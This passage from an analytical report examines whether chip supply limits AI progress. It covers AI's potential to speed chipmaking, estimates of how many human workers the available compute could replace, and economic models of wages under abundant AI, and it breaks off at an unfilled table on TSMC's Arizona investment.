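That is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high because it comes from researchers' own impressions. But the recent gain per point may be higher than the average. If the first 8 points had raised productivity by a factor of only 1.2, the last 8 would have raised it by a factor of 3.3, or about 16% per point. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect is growing, and companies have released stronger models since the April survey.

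These figures all measure how much work researchers get done, not how much faster algorithms improve when the compute for experiments stays fixed, so they provide little evidence about the elasticity.

### An experiment that could settle it

An AI company could test whether better software can make up for scarce chips by randomly varying the labour and compute its research teams get. Ho and Whitfill propose randomizing compute budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying AI labour, which is cheaper than moving people between teams. After several months, the company would measure how much less compute each team's methods need to train a model of a given ability.

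Estimating the elasticity would require large differences in labour. If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling labour while compute stays fixed speeds up progress 1.33 times with an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.46 times with an elasticity of 2. Chance variation could easily hide that gap. With a hundred times the labour, progress is about 2 times faster in the first case and 30 times faster in the second. Cunningham and colleagues' cheapest suggestion is to ask managers what they could do with twice the researchers or twice the compute. Because these are only doublings, the answers would reveal little about the elasticity, though they could show how much weight compute has.

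The company would also have to retrain models of several sizes, up to its largest, with the winning methods. If methods found in small experiments kept their advantage in large models, researchers could keep improving software for a long time with a fixed stock of chips. A limit on chip supply would slow those improvements too if the advantage disappeared as models grew. Only a few companies have enough chips for this test, and they could not use those chips to serve customers or train their next model while it ran.

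## Whether AI can speed up chipmaking

Better software gets more work out of existing chips. AI might also help to produce more and better chips, because it can now do some of the work of the engineers who design chips, chipmaking machines and fabs. But much of the time in chipmaking is spent waiting for machines to be free to process wafers, for new equipment to be tested or for concrete to harden, and faster engineering shortens these delays only a little.

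### A fab engineer's estimate

The trade association SEMI (2025) expected advanced chipmaking capacity to grow about 14% a year. An engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States thinks that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would raise this to only 17 or 18% over the next two or three years. After three years, the industry would have about 8 to 11% more capacity than it would without such AI. The engineer is fairly confident about which steps are hard to speed up but calls the 17 or 18% figure a guess.

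Supplying the machines is one of those steps. The engineer says ASML makes 65 EUV machines a year, which matches ASML's own figure. The engineer also gives 65 as the quarterly output, but Tom's Hardware reports that the company sold 17 in the third quarter. Assembling one takes four or five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab. AI could improve the planning, but suppliers would still have to make more parts.

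Leading-edge fabs have usually needed one to two years of test runs to get yield, the share of chips that work, high enough. Suppose each round takes 16 weeks, with the wafers spending 14 weeks in the fab and engineers spending two weeks working out what to change. If AI made the engineers' part ten times faster, it would take less than two days and the round would take 14.2 weeks, so the fab would complete only about 13% more rounds a year. AI would help much more if it chose better experiments, so that the fab reached its target yield in three rounds instead of six.

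Simulation could in principle replace some of the test runs. The engineer doubts this will happen soon, because sensors may not record the signal that would explain a defect, and some faults appear only when a fab processes a thousand wafers a day.

Other delays come from physics and chemistry. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and builders cannot install equipment until the structure is ready. New machines then have to run for weeks or months before slow-developing faults appear.

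The engineer expects little more from humanoid robots. Leading fabs already automate almost everything except maintenance and repair, and a robot that fitted the wrong seal could ruin very expensive production. Technicians are scarce, but entry-level courses take only 8 to 10 weeks, so companies could train new technicians faster than they could build and test robots.

### Why 14% is the wrong baseline for AI

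The 14% describes wafers for all kinds of advanced chips. SEMI forecast that fabs able to make chips at 7 nanometres or below would go from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year, far faster, because

growth in AI compute = growth in wafers × growth in AI's share of them × growth in computing power per wafer.

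Epoch AI estimated that AI accounted for about 12% of advanced processor dies in 2025, so its share had a lot of room to grow. Computing power per packaging wafer rose about 1.4-fold that year. The table also applies that rate to processor wafers, as a rough approximation.

| Case | Wafers | AI's share | Power per wafer | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI, share fixed | 1.14 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.60 |
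| The engineer's speed-up | 1.18 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.65 |
| AI's share grows by a quarter | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 2.00 |
| AI speeds up chip design instead | 1.14 | 1 | 2 | 2.28 |

The 2 in the last row is an assumption, not a forecast, but it shows that AI could speed up the growth of compute considerably by improving the chips, even if the engineer is right about fabs.

The baseline is also out of date. Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026) reports that SEMI now expects equipment spending at fabs that use 300-millimetre wafers to rise 31% in 2026, to $149 billion. Reaching $227 billion in 2029 would take another 15% a year. ASML's 65 EUV machines this year will add roughly a quarter to the 250 to 300 already in fabs, and its plans for 2027 and 2028 imply a similar rate. So the number of EUV machines is already growing faster than the engineer expects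 advanced capacity to grow with AI's help. The number of wafers should grow more slowly, because newer processes need more EUV passes per wafer and memory makers are buying machines too.

Upgrades to installed machines will supply some of the extra output, and ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expects them to ease the shortage, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). If engineers, human or AI, got 10% more wafers out of each of 300 machines, the gain would equal 30 new machines, or nearly half a year of ASML's output. This would require no new mirrors, but the other equipment in the fabs would have to process the extra wafers.

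### Whether labour holds back production

Wages probably make up only 20 to 30% of a modern fab's costs. It is tempting to conclude that labour cannot be much of a bottleneck, and that AI workers would therefore change little. But an input's share of costs does not show how much its scarcity limits growth. Economists often describe production with a formula such as

Y = L^0.25 × K^0.75,

where Y is output, L is labour and K is capital, meaning machines and buildings. If companies pay each input according to what it adds to output, wages are always 25% of the total, whether workers are scarce or plentiful. Now suppose the number of workers stays fixed while companies keep adding machines. Ten times the machines produce only 5.6 times the output. Eventually the whole output goes into replacing machines that wear out, and growth stops for lack of workers. Wages are still 25%.

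By the same formula, ten times the labour with the same machines would raise output by 78%. That is far too high for a fab already running at full capacity, because extra engineers cannot add machine hours. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and capital, but in a full fab the short-run elasticity is probably much closer to zero.

Over a longer period, labour matters more than a fab's wage bill suggests, because people also build the machines that the fab buys. If the limit on chip production is a lack of skilled people, as Negele and colleagues conclude, AI could relieve the shortage wherever the work is done on a computer. The craft work on Zeiss's mirrors would need capable robots, or AI good enough to guide less experienced people through it. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast by the research group Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill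 describe an "industrial explosion" in three phases. The first is human labour directed by AI, the second is machines that reproduce themselves without people, and the third is manufacturing with atomic precision.

### When AI designs the chips

Forethought distinguishes two ways in which AI could improve its own hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the better chips run better AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips, which run more AI and more robots.

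The technology loop could make chips about three million times more energy-efficient before reaching a physical limit. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, so one joule is enough for at most 3 × 10^20 erasures. An 8-bit operation needs about 10 erasures, which allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 on current chips. Forethought expects only about a 200-fold gain from the current type of technology, and the rest would require new inventions.

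This loop can also run faster than the production loop, because an existing fab can make a new design. Suppose a chip takes 52 weeks to design and 28 to manufacture. If AI made design ten times as fast, the total would fall from 80 weeks to about 33. Design also accounts for much of the improvement in AI chips. On a very large chip running typical AI models, moving from 7- to 3-nanometre manufacturing alone gives at most about a 1.45-fold gain. But a new manufacturing process still needs months of test wafers, and designers who release chips more often may gain less from each one.

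### When robots build the fabs

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes the strongest case for rapid growth in production. It estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the physical work. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. He argues that such AI could also control robots, which would be cheap. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

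Binder then uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list the equipment and buildings each industry needs. In the model, robots replace workers, and the economy reinvests its output in making more of everything, including robots. Binder finds that the whole system would double roughly every year without any new technology. At that rate, $100 of equipment produces another $100 of equipment in a year, after replacing what wears out. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. In a Forethought podcast, Binder defends roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation.

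He also replies to the objection that people would still have to do some of the work. If they had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. This argument works for tasks that people can learn quickly, but it is less convincing for polishing EUV mirrors, which takes years of training.

Every input essential to leading-edge chips has to keep pace, and the averages in the tables do not show whether each one can. If the number of EUV machines cannot double each year, output of advanced chips cannot do so for long either. Chipmakers had barely begun to use EUV in 2017, and the tables record only how much equipment an industry owns, which leaves out the time its engineers need to make it work well. Robots could perhaps run on older chips, but that would not help the data centres that need the newest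 ones.

Chipmaking can grow fast despite long lead times, but only with a great deal of construction in advance. If a new fab takes four years to reach full production, the industry must already be building all the capacity it will add over the next four years. The last column uses SEMI's forecast of 1.16 million advanced wafers a month in 2026 and assumes that each fab makes 50,000 a month.

| Growth in capacity | Capacity under construction, as a multiple of existing capacity | Number of fabs |
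|---|---|---|
| 14% a year | 0.7 | 16 |
| 18% a year | 0.9 | 22 |
| Doubling every two years | 3 | 70 |
| Doubling every year | 15 | 350 |

At an estimated $28 billion per fab, 70 fabs would cost about $2 trillion and 350 would cost almost $10 trillion. Robots might reduce the cost, but they would first have to exist in large numbers.

Binder thinks total production would take several years to double after AGI arrived, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in two. The Samsung engineer's figure of 18% a year also means doubling in about four years. The two therefore roughly agree about the first few years and disagree mainly about whether growth then speeds up.

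### What AI has done so far

The clearest uses of AI in chipmaking are in design, though few time savings have been measured there. Before a chip is manufactured, engineers may run millions of simulations and have to sort through thousands of resulting problems. AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* describes AI agents that group similar failures and help resolve them. AMD sells AI chips, so it has a reason to praise the results. Sorting failures faster shortens the whole project only if other work doesn't delay it.

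The best-known result in the field is disputed. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, with results that matched or beat those of human experts. Google has since used it for several generations of TPUs. When a team at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the result, it found that older methods often did better. Google replied that the team had not trained the system beforehand and had used too little computing power. Google's use of the system in real products is good evidence that it works, but not that it beats the best alternatives.

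Larger speed-ups have come in mask computation. Light blurs and bends as it passes through a lithography machine, so software has to distort the pattern on each mask in advance for the printed shape to come out right. Nvidia said in 2023 that its cuLitho software could do this overnight for a mask that had previously taken two weeks. Samsung has adopted the software, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Most of this gain comes from moving the calculation to GPUs rather than from AI. Saving two weeks also matters little in a project that lasts more than a year, unless engineers have to correct the masks repeatedly.

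Fewer public measurements are available for work inside the fab. Researchers at the toolmaker Lam Research ran a contest in 2023 in which people and algorithms developed a recipe for one etching step on a simulated process. The best approach, in which an expert began and an algorithm finished, cost half as much as using the expert alone. This is a substantial saving on the kind of trial and error that slows yield learning, but a real fab has to tune hundreds of steps that affect one another. Samsung (2026) is applying AI agents to quality control and still describes the move to volume production as a significant challenge, because small variations can noticeably lower the yield of its newest memory.

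AI could also help schedule which wafer each machine processes next. In a simple queue with random arrivals, a wafer waits on average 9 times as long as its processing takes if the machine is busy 90% of the time, and 19 times as long if it is busy 95% of the time. Wafers therefore spend part of their months in a fab waiting, and better schedules can reduce that time. Fabs already move urgent test wafers to the front of the queue, so better scheduling would help yield learning less than it would help ordinary production.

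Samsung is more hopeful about robots than its engineer is. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026) reports that in March the company presented a plan for a fab in which humanoid robots inspect equipment. Samsung showed different kinds of robots working together in a digital twin, a software model of its Pyeongtaek plant. It also describes training robots with both simulations and data from real robots. These are plans and tests, so they are not yet evidence against the engineer's doubts.

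ASML uses AI to help write software. The company bought about 11% of the French developer Mistral AI in 2025, and *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* says Mistral's model plays a "pivotal role" in developing ASML's systems. That could bring upgrades sooner, but it does not help Zeiss make the mirrors for ASML's machines.

### How a speed-up would show

The most direct test of whether AI speeds up chipmaking is how long a fab takes to go from groundbreaking to full yield. If AI speeds up yield learning, the first stage to shorten should be the ramp-up, which now takes one to two years. A single fast fab would be weak evidence, because a company can also move quickly by copying an existing plant or paying for extra shifts. Stronger evidence would be two or three new process nodes in a row that reached their planned yield within about six months, preferably at more than one company. TSMC's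 July estimate of five to seven years for a new process shows no sign of a speedup yet.

A shorter ramp-up would not by itself make capacity grow faster for long. If the industry started the same number of fabs each year and each reached full production a year sooner, output would jump once and then grow as before. Sustaining faster growth would also require more machines. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's current plans would lead to about 110 in 2028, and customers' money and new buildings could explain that increase without help from AI.

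## How much human work the available chips can replace

Every task that AI performs requires chips, so researchers have tried to estimate how many workers the available chips could replace. Estimates for OpenAI's chips in 2025 vary from about 100,000 workers to hundreds of millions, mostly because it is unclear how much computing it takes to do an hour of human work.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

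In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on its chips. It divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number of tokens equivalent to one person's working day.

The researchers estimated daily output in two ways. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 480,000 of them to run models for users. Chips rarely reach full speed in this work, so the researchers assumed 5 to 30% of the maximum, which gives about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The other calculation starts from use. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, at perhaps 4,000 tokens each, and customers who connect their own software to the model added about a quarter as many again:

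4 billion × 4,000 × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens a day.

Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion.

For the human side, Epoch AI used a thinking speed of 380 words a minute. At three quarters of a word per token, an eight-hour day comes to

380 × 60 × 8 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 240,000 tokens,

and 19 trillion ÷ 240,000 is about 80 million workers.

That result treats one of GPT-5's tokens as equal to one token of human thought. A more direct comparison uses tests by METR, an organisation that times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 2.4 million to 24 million digital workers.

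Epoch AI's combined median estimate is the equivalent of 7 million workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to about 300 million. Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but only about 0.2% of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers.

An older method, which divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain, is a poor guide to work that AI can already do. At 10^15 operations a second per brain, OpenAI's chips would equal only about 100,000 workers. But by Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 did an hour's coding with at most 6 × 10^17 operations, a sixth of the 3.6 × 10^18 that such a brain would perform in an hour.

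### Tasks and jobs

The 7 million figure covers only tasks AI can do. GPT-5 failed at many things people do easily, however many tokens it used, and most jobs include some of those things. If AI can do 60% of the work in an office of 100 people, extra chips cannot replace the work of more than 60 people, and someone still has to check the results. The amount of work replaced is therefore limited by chip capacity or by the amount of work AI can do well enough, whichever is smaller.

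In 2025 there were probably too few chips to do all the work AI was capable of. Doing 0.2% of the world's work, equivalent to 7 million workers, would have fully occupied OpenAI's chips. But people used much of that capacity for questions that nobody would have paid a person to answer, so the chips replaced far fewer than 7 million workers. The estimate could also understate the economic effect, because AI can do some things that no person can.

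### Newer estimates

OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. That growth alone would have raised the 7 million to 28 million by October 2026. Newer chips also run more agents for the same amount of arithmetic, by a factor of about 1.8 in the latest year Epoch AI measured, which would raise the figure to about 50 million.

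These figures apply to a model like GPT-5, and newer models can cost more to run. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, costs $30 per million output tokens, three times as much as GPT-5 did. If the higher price reflects extra computing, the same chips could run only about 9 to 17 million AI workers using GPT-5.5. The estimates of developers' chip fleets are also uncertain, because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI (2026) often infers their computing power from their electricity capacity and spending.

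Other estimates cover the whole world. The blog post *Compute as People* calculates from METR's data and market prices that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that AI can do. At that rate, the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people at any moment, or nearly 1% of the world's billion or so knowledge workers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates 6.8 million for early 2026. One of its methods starts from AI companies' revenue, about $90 billion a year, so it measures the work customers pay for rather than the work chips could do.

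The most recent estimate is much higher. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Jason Li calculated in October 2026 that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using leading models, or billions using efficient open ones. Epoch AI's newsletter said this would exceed the number of American workers, which is about 160 million. With leading models, the number of agents exceeds 160 million only near the top of the range. But an agent can work three eight-hour shifts a day, so 33 million to 171 million agents could work as many hours as 100 million to 510 million people.

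| Chips counted | Basis of the estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, 2025 | Arithmetic of a human brain | about 100,000 workers |
| OpenAI's, 2025 | Tokens | 7 million workers |
| Nvidia's, end of 2024 | Chip time per hour of expert work | 8 million at any moment |
| The world's, early 2026 | Revenue and other methods | 6.8 million workers |
| The world's, through 2027 | Memory | 33–171 million agents at once |

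An agent may do much more or much less work in an hour than a person does. A fast agent can finish a task that takes a person an hour in minutes, while an agent that fails still uses the chips but doesn't complete the work.

### How many tokens the world's chips can produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the supply of tokens from the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, the main Blackwell types, that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These chips provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The study assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model that scored about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of ability, and that each user receives at least 35 tokens a second. The researchers calculated output from the chips' specifications, then corrected it using 111 test runs on real hardware, which lowered the estimate for a rack of GB200s by more than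 a third.

The result depends heavily on how much text the model has to take into account, called its context. The last column of the table converts a day's output into a number of workers, using the 800,000 to 8 million tokens that GPT-5 needed for a day of METR's tasks.

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Output per second | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (ordinary use) | 20 billion | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
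| 25,000 (average coding request) | 6 billion | 65 million to 650 million |
| 128,000 (long agent session) | 0.5 billion | 5 million to 54 million |

An agent that works for hours builds up a long context, so the lower rows are the better guide to how much human work the chips can replace. Even those figures hold only if every chip serves users all day and none trains new models.

The last row is broadly consistent with Li's estimate. Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4-fold a year, or nearly 12-fold by the end of 2027, which would increase the range from 5 to 54 million workers to about 60 to 620 million. Li's estimate, counting agents by hours, is 100 to 510 million. The agreement is only modest support, since both estimates come from Epoch AI and neither establishes how much an hour of an agent's work is worth.

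### Why long contexts cut capacity

To answer a request, chips process the prompt and then generate the answer one token at a time. While processing the prompt, they pass each token through the model's parameters and compare it with the tokens before it. For a prompt 16 times as long, the first operation takes 16 times as much computation and the second takes 16² = 256 times as much.

A rack of 72 GB200s can read a prompt of 8,000 tokens in about 1 millisecond in theory, of which passing tokens through the parameters takes roughly 0.7 and comparing them 0.3. A prompt of 128,000 tokens would take about

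0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 256 ≈ 88 milliseconds,

and the answer is still only 1,000 tokens long. Epoch AI's full calculation, which includes writing and the correction from real tests, gives a 40-fold fall in output.

Writing also becomes slower, because the chips store the results of reading in a cache in high-bandwidth memory and have to go through a user's whole cache for each new token they write. The cache takes up about 280 megabytes for a context of 8,000 tokens and 4.5 gigabytes for one of 128,000. With the model loaded, the rack has 12.9 terabytes of memory left, enough for about 46,000 contexts of 8,000 tokens or 2,900 of 128,000.

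The study treats every request as new, so it probably overstates the computation agents need to read text, since they mostly return to text they have already processed. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. In August 2026, agents on OpenRouter used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion, but more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from stored text. Stored text still occupies memory, so processors limit agents less and high-bandwidth memory limits them more.

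### Whether demand will outgrow supply

Companies worldwide were processing about 5 billion tokens a second when the May study appeared, counting both those read and those written. If models read eight tokens for each one they write, they were writing about 570 million a second. The Blackwell chips alone could have generated that many running a model like K2.6, except at the longest contexts.

Demand would be much higher if more people used AI as heavily as some software engineers do. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million written tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day, enough to buy 25 million tokens from K2.6. If each of the roughly 14 million engineers who use AI daily used 1 million to 25 million tokens a day, together they would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.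 The high figure is eight times what the Blackwell chips could produce at the longest contexts.

Epoch AI estimates that demand grows about tenfold a year. With supply growing 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply rises by a factor of 10 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 2.9 each year. If supply was 6 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, demand would have overtaken it within five months if it started at 4 billion, but would take just over three years if it started at 200 million.

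The tenfold figure is much less reliable than the 3.4-fold figure. It comes from the number of tokens that companies processed, which is limited by their chips. If tokens grew tenfold while hardware capacity grew 3.4-fold, then smaller models, better software, stored text or idle chips must account for the remaining factor of three. The growth therefore does not measure unmet demand for a model of fixed size. Rising GPU rents and Anthropic's decision to lower customers' quotas at busy hours are better evidence of a shortage.

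Business Today's *AI agents are coming for every day tasks* reports that Goldman Sachs expects token use to grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, to 120 quadrillion a month. That is about 2.2-fold a year, slower than Epoch AI's estimate for supply, so chips would eventually sit idle. But the forecast implies only 5 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026, which is too low, because 5 billion a second is already about 13 quadrillion a month.

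In a chip shortage, Epoch AI expects providers to reserve the largest models for customers who can pay the most, such as software companies, while everyday users move to smaller ones. AI would then first replace the work where each token saves the most in wages.

### Restrepo's model of wages

Chip supply also affects what people earn for work that AI can do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do every kind of valuable work if it has enough compute. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. In the model, the amount of a task that gets done is

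X = L + Q ÷ α,

where L is hours of human work, Q is the compute that companies devote to the task, and α is the compute that does as much as one hour of human work. An hour of work is then worth as much as α units of compute, so in the long run

wage = α × price of compute.

If AI needs 500,000 tokens to do the coding a person does in an hour, and a million tokens cost $10, the hourly wage for that coding settles at $5. An employer would not pay more, because the tokens would be cheaper. If the wage fell below $5, employers would hire people instead of buying tokens, which would push the wage back up. People who can do several tasks move to the one that takes AI the most compute.

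Restrepo distinguishes essential work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from work that can stay at a fixed level, perhaps hospitality or crafts. AI eventually takes part in all the essential work. People may keep some of the other work to themselves, but they earn less than the cost of the compute that would replace them, since otherwise companies would automate their work.

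As compute grows without limit, wages stop rising and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Chip production affects how soon that happens. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. At the low end, the brains of the world's 3.5 billion workers together perform 3.5 × 10^25 operations a second, while the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 perform about 2 × 10^22. Total compute would need to grow about 1,750-fold to match the workers, which would take about 8 years if it grew 2.5-fold a year and about 33 years at 1.25-fold. If AI needs far less arithmetic than a brain, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, chips would match the workers sooner.

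The path to this outcome depends on whether compute is scarce. If it is, companies first automate the tasks that need the least compute, and wages change gradually. If compute is plentiful, companies automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and wages in the affected occupation can drop suddenly. A chip shortage would therefore give workers more time to move to other tasks.

In the model, total wages end up higher than before AI, as long as compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Workers could set up a separate economy without AI and earn what they earned before AI, so the wider economy has to offer them at least as much. That argument fails if workers also need land or energy, because they would have to outbid the owners of AI for these. Restrepo thinks AI would limit this problem by helping to expand the supply of both.

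### If physical work is harder to automate

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes one assumption. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as walking or handling objects. Bara assumes that physical tasks take far more compute than mental ones and that some essential ones may be impossible to automate. Output is

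Y = C^(1−β) × P^β,

where C is mental work, P is physical work and β is the weight on physical work. If AI does all the mental work and only people can do the physical work, labour's share of income settles at β instead of zero. With β = 0.5, workers keep half of all income however much compute there is.

Labour's share stays constant only because this formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between mental and physical work. If the two were harder to substitute for each other, labour's share would rise as compute grew, and if they were easier to substitute, it would fall towards zero.

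Bara's numerical example greatly overstates how long physical work would stay with people. It assumes compute grows 22% a year and puts the automation of physical work about 92 years away. But it uses 10^22 operations as the world's compute for a whole year, while the note's introduction gives that figure as capacity per second. Correcting this reduces the 92 years to about 6. The example also assumes only about 500,000 full-time workers. With 3.5 billion workers and the corrected compute, the time is about 50 years at the same growth rate and about 11 years if compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The general result about labour's share does not depend on these numbers.

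### What a rise in compute prices would do

According to Epoch AI's 2025 figures, AI costs much less than a person for the same programming task. An engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour spent fixing a program. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for such a task, which cost $1 to $10 at $10 per million tokens.

If compute became ten times as expensive and token prices rose in proportion, the task would cost $10 to $100. AI would still be much cheaper where it used few tokens, but a task that took a million tokens would cost $100, as much as the best-paid engineer and twice as much as one earning $50. Employers would then keep people for the tasks that use the most tokens.

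A rise of that size looks unlikely in the near future. The 30% rise in GPU rents in the year to May 2026 would add at most $3 to the cost of the task. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a tenfold rise in compute prices would cancel less than a year's progress. K2.6 is about as capable as GPT-5 but costs $4 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-5, so the task might cost $0.40 to $4 if K2.6 needs as many tokens as GPT-5.

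However, those prices apply while AI does a small share of the work. If employers tried to replace a billion knowledge workers when there were only enough chips to replace tens of millions, they would bid up the price of compute until most employers gave up. A limit on chip supply could therefore protect many jobs, even though AI looks far cheaper than people today.

### The comparative-advantage argument

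Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that a limited supply of chips could leave people with well-paid work even if AI were better at everything. His argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains when each producer does what it is best at relative to its other options. For example, a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because the investor's time is worth more when spent on deals.

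Smith applies this to compute. Suppose a certain amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value an hour doing a doctor's work or $2,000 doing an electrical engineer's, while a human doctor produces $200 an hour. Using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medical care. It is better to use the AI for engineering and have the person see patients, even though the AI would produce five times as much value as a doctor.

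The example shows that the person has useful work, but not how much it pays. If five hours of the human doctor's work are worth one hour of AI's, patients will pay the doctor no more per hour than a fifth of the hourly price of the compute, and no more than the $200 the work is worth.

| Price of the compute | Most the human doctor can earn per hour |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 |
| $50 | $10 |
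| $10 | $2 |

*Why I'm worried about job loss* makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that even if comparative advantage holds, wages could collapse and most of the gains could go to the owners of capital. Another reply to Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, argues that the theory's simplifying assumptions no longer hold once AI becomes powerful enough.

Smith replies that abundant compute would not make this problem worse. As AI produces more, society becomes richer and wants more from AI, so compute always has a more valuable use. Restrepo's model supports part of this argument, since the price of compute never reaches zero and workers as a group can end up better off. But the price does fall to a floor in the model, and wages stop growing while the economy continues to expand. A low wage in dollars might still buy a lot if AI made most goods cheap.

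Food, housing and energy are the most likely exceptions, and wages could fall too low to buy enough of them to live on. Smith accepts this danger and compares it to what happened to horses. They could still pull loads after motor vehicles arrived, but the land and care they needed had become worth more in other uses. If owners of AI can turn any amount of energy into profitable compute, they might bid up the price of energy until people cannot afford to live on what they earn.

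Chip manufacturing limits how fast energy can be turned into compute. Smith cites Rock's Law, which says the cost of a fab doubles every four years, as evidence that chips are hard to make for reasons other than energy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a modern fab also produces far more computing power than an old one. The long lead times for fabs and EUV machines support Smith's point better. If these manufacturing limits eased, people would depend more on governments to keep energy affordable. When Smith republished the essay two years later, he recommended legal limits on the resources that data centres use.

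### Data that could decide between the arguments

Employers' records could show whether the limited supply of chips is protecting jobs. The useful figures are the tokens needed per finished task, the price of those tokens, and the hours and pay of people who do the same work. Restrepo's model predicts different patterns depending on what is scarce.

| | Chips are the limit | AI's abilities are the limit |
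|---|---|---|
| Chip rents | High, with few idle chips | Low or falling |
| What companies automate first | Tasks that need the least compute | Whatever AI learns to do first |
| Wages for automated tasks | Fall gradually | Can fall suddenly |

The order in which tasks are automated is the most useful of these signs, because many other things affect wages. Suppose AI can do two kinds of task equally well, but one needs ten times as many tokens per hour of human work. If companies automate both at once, compute is not limiting automation. If people keep the work that needs more tokens and lose it when token prices fall, chips are the limit.

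Small price changes will reveal little about whether a lack of chips protects jobs. A 30% rise takes the cost of the coding task from at most $10 to at most $13, still far below a person's pay, so few employers would change their plans. Quotas are a better test because a company that reaches its quota cannot get more tokens at the usual price. If such companies hired more people or gave existing staff more hours than similar companies without quotas did, that would be good evidence that a lack of chips protects jobs.

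To test Smith's argument, researchers would also have to follow people after AI takes over their tasks and compare their new pay with the cost of food, housing and energy. If real pay held up while compute was scarce and fell as it became plentiful, scarcity would have been protecting wages. If real pay fell while chip rents were still high, comparative advantage would not be protecting people even under the conditions Smith describes. If pay held steady even when AI was cheap and capable, that would suggest that something else protects workers, such as customers who prefer to deal with a person.

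Most of the evidence so far is about tasks rather than whole jobs. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos published a survey of 1,106 employed American adults in August 2026. One in five said AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor. This shows that AI is already replacing some human work, but the coworkers may have moved to other tasks at the same pay.

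## Whether the supply chain can be rebuilt in other countries

A crisis in Taiwan would do less damage if other countries could make AI chips themselves. The United States and China are both trying. TSMC is building fabs in Arizona with government support, while China has to manage without the newest chipmaking machines. Both countries now make advanced processors, but neither can yet produce a finished AI chip without parts or machines from abroad.

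### TSMC's fabs in Arizona

TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, 22 times the amount it announced in 2020. TSMC's announcements and the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) document the increases in between.

| Announced | Total planned investment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
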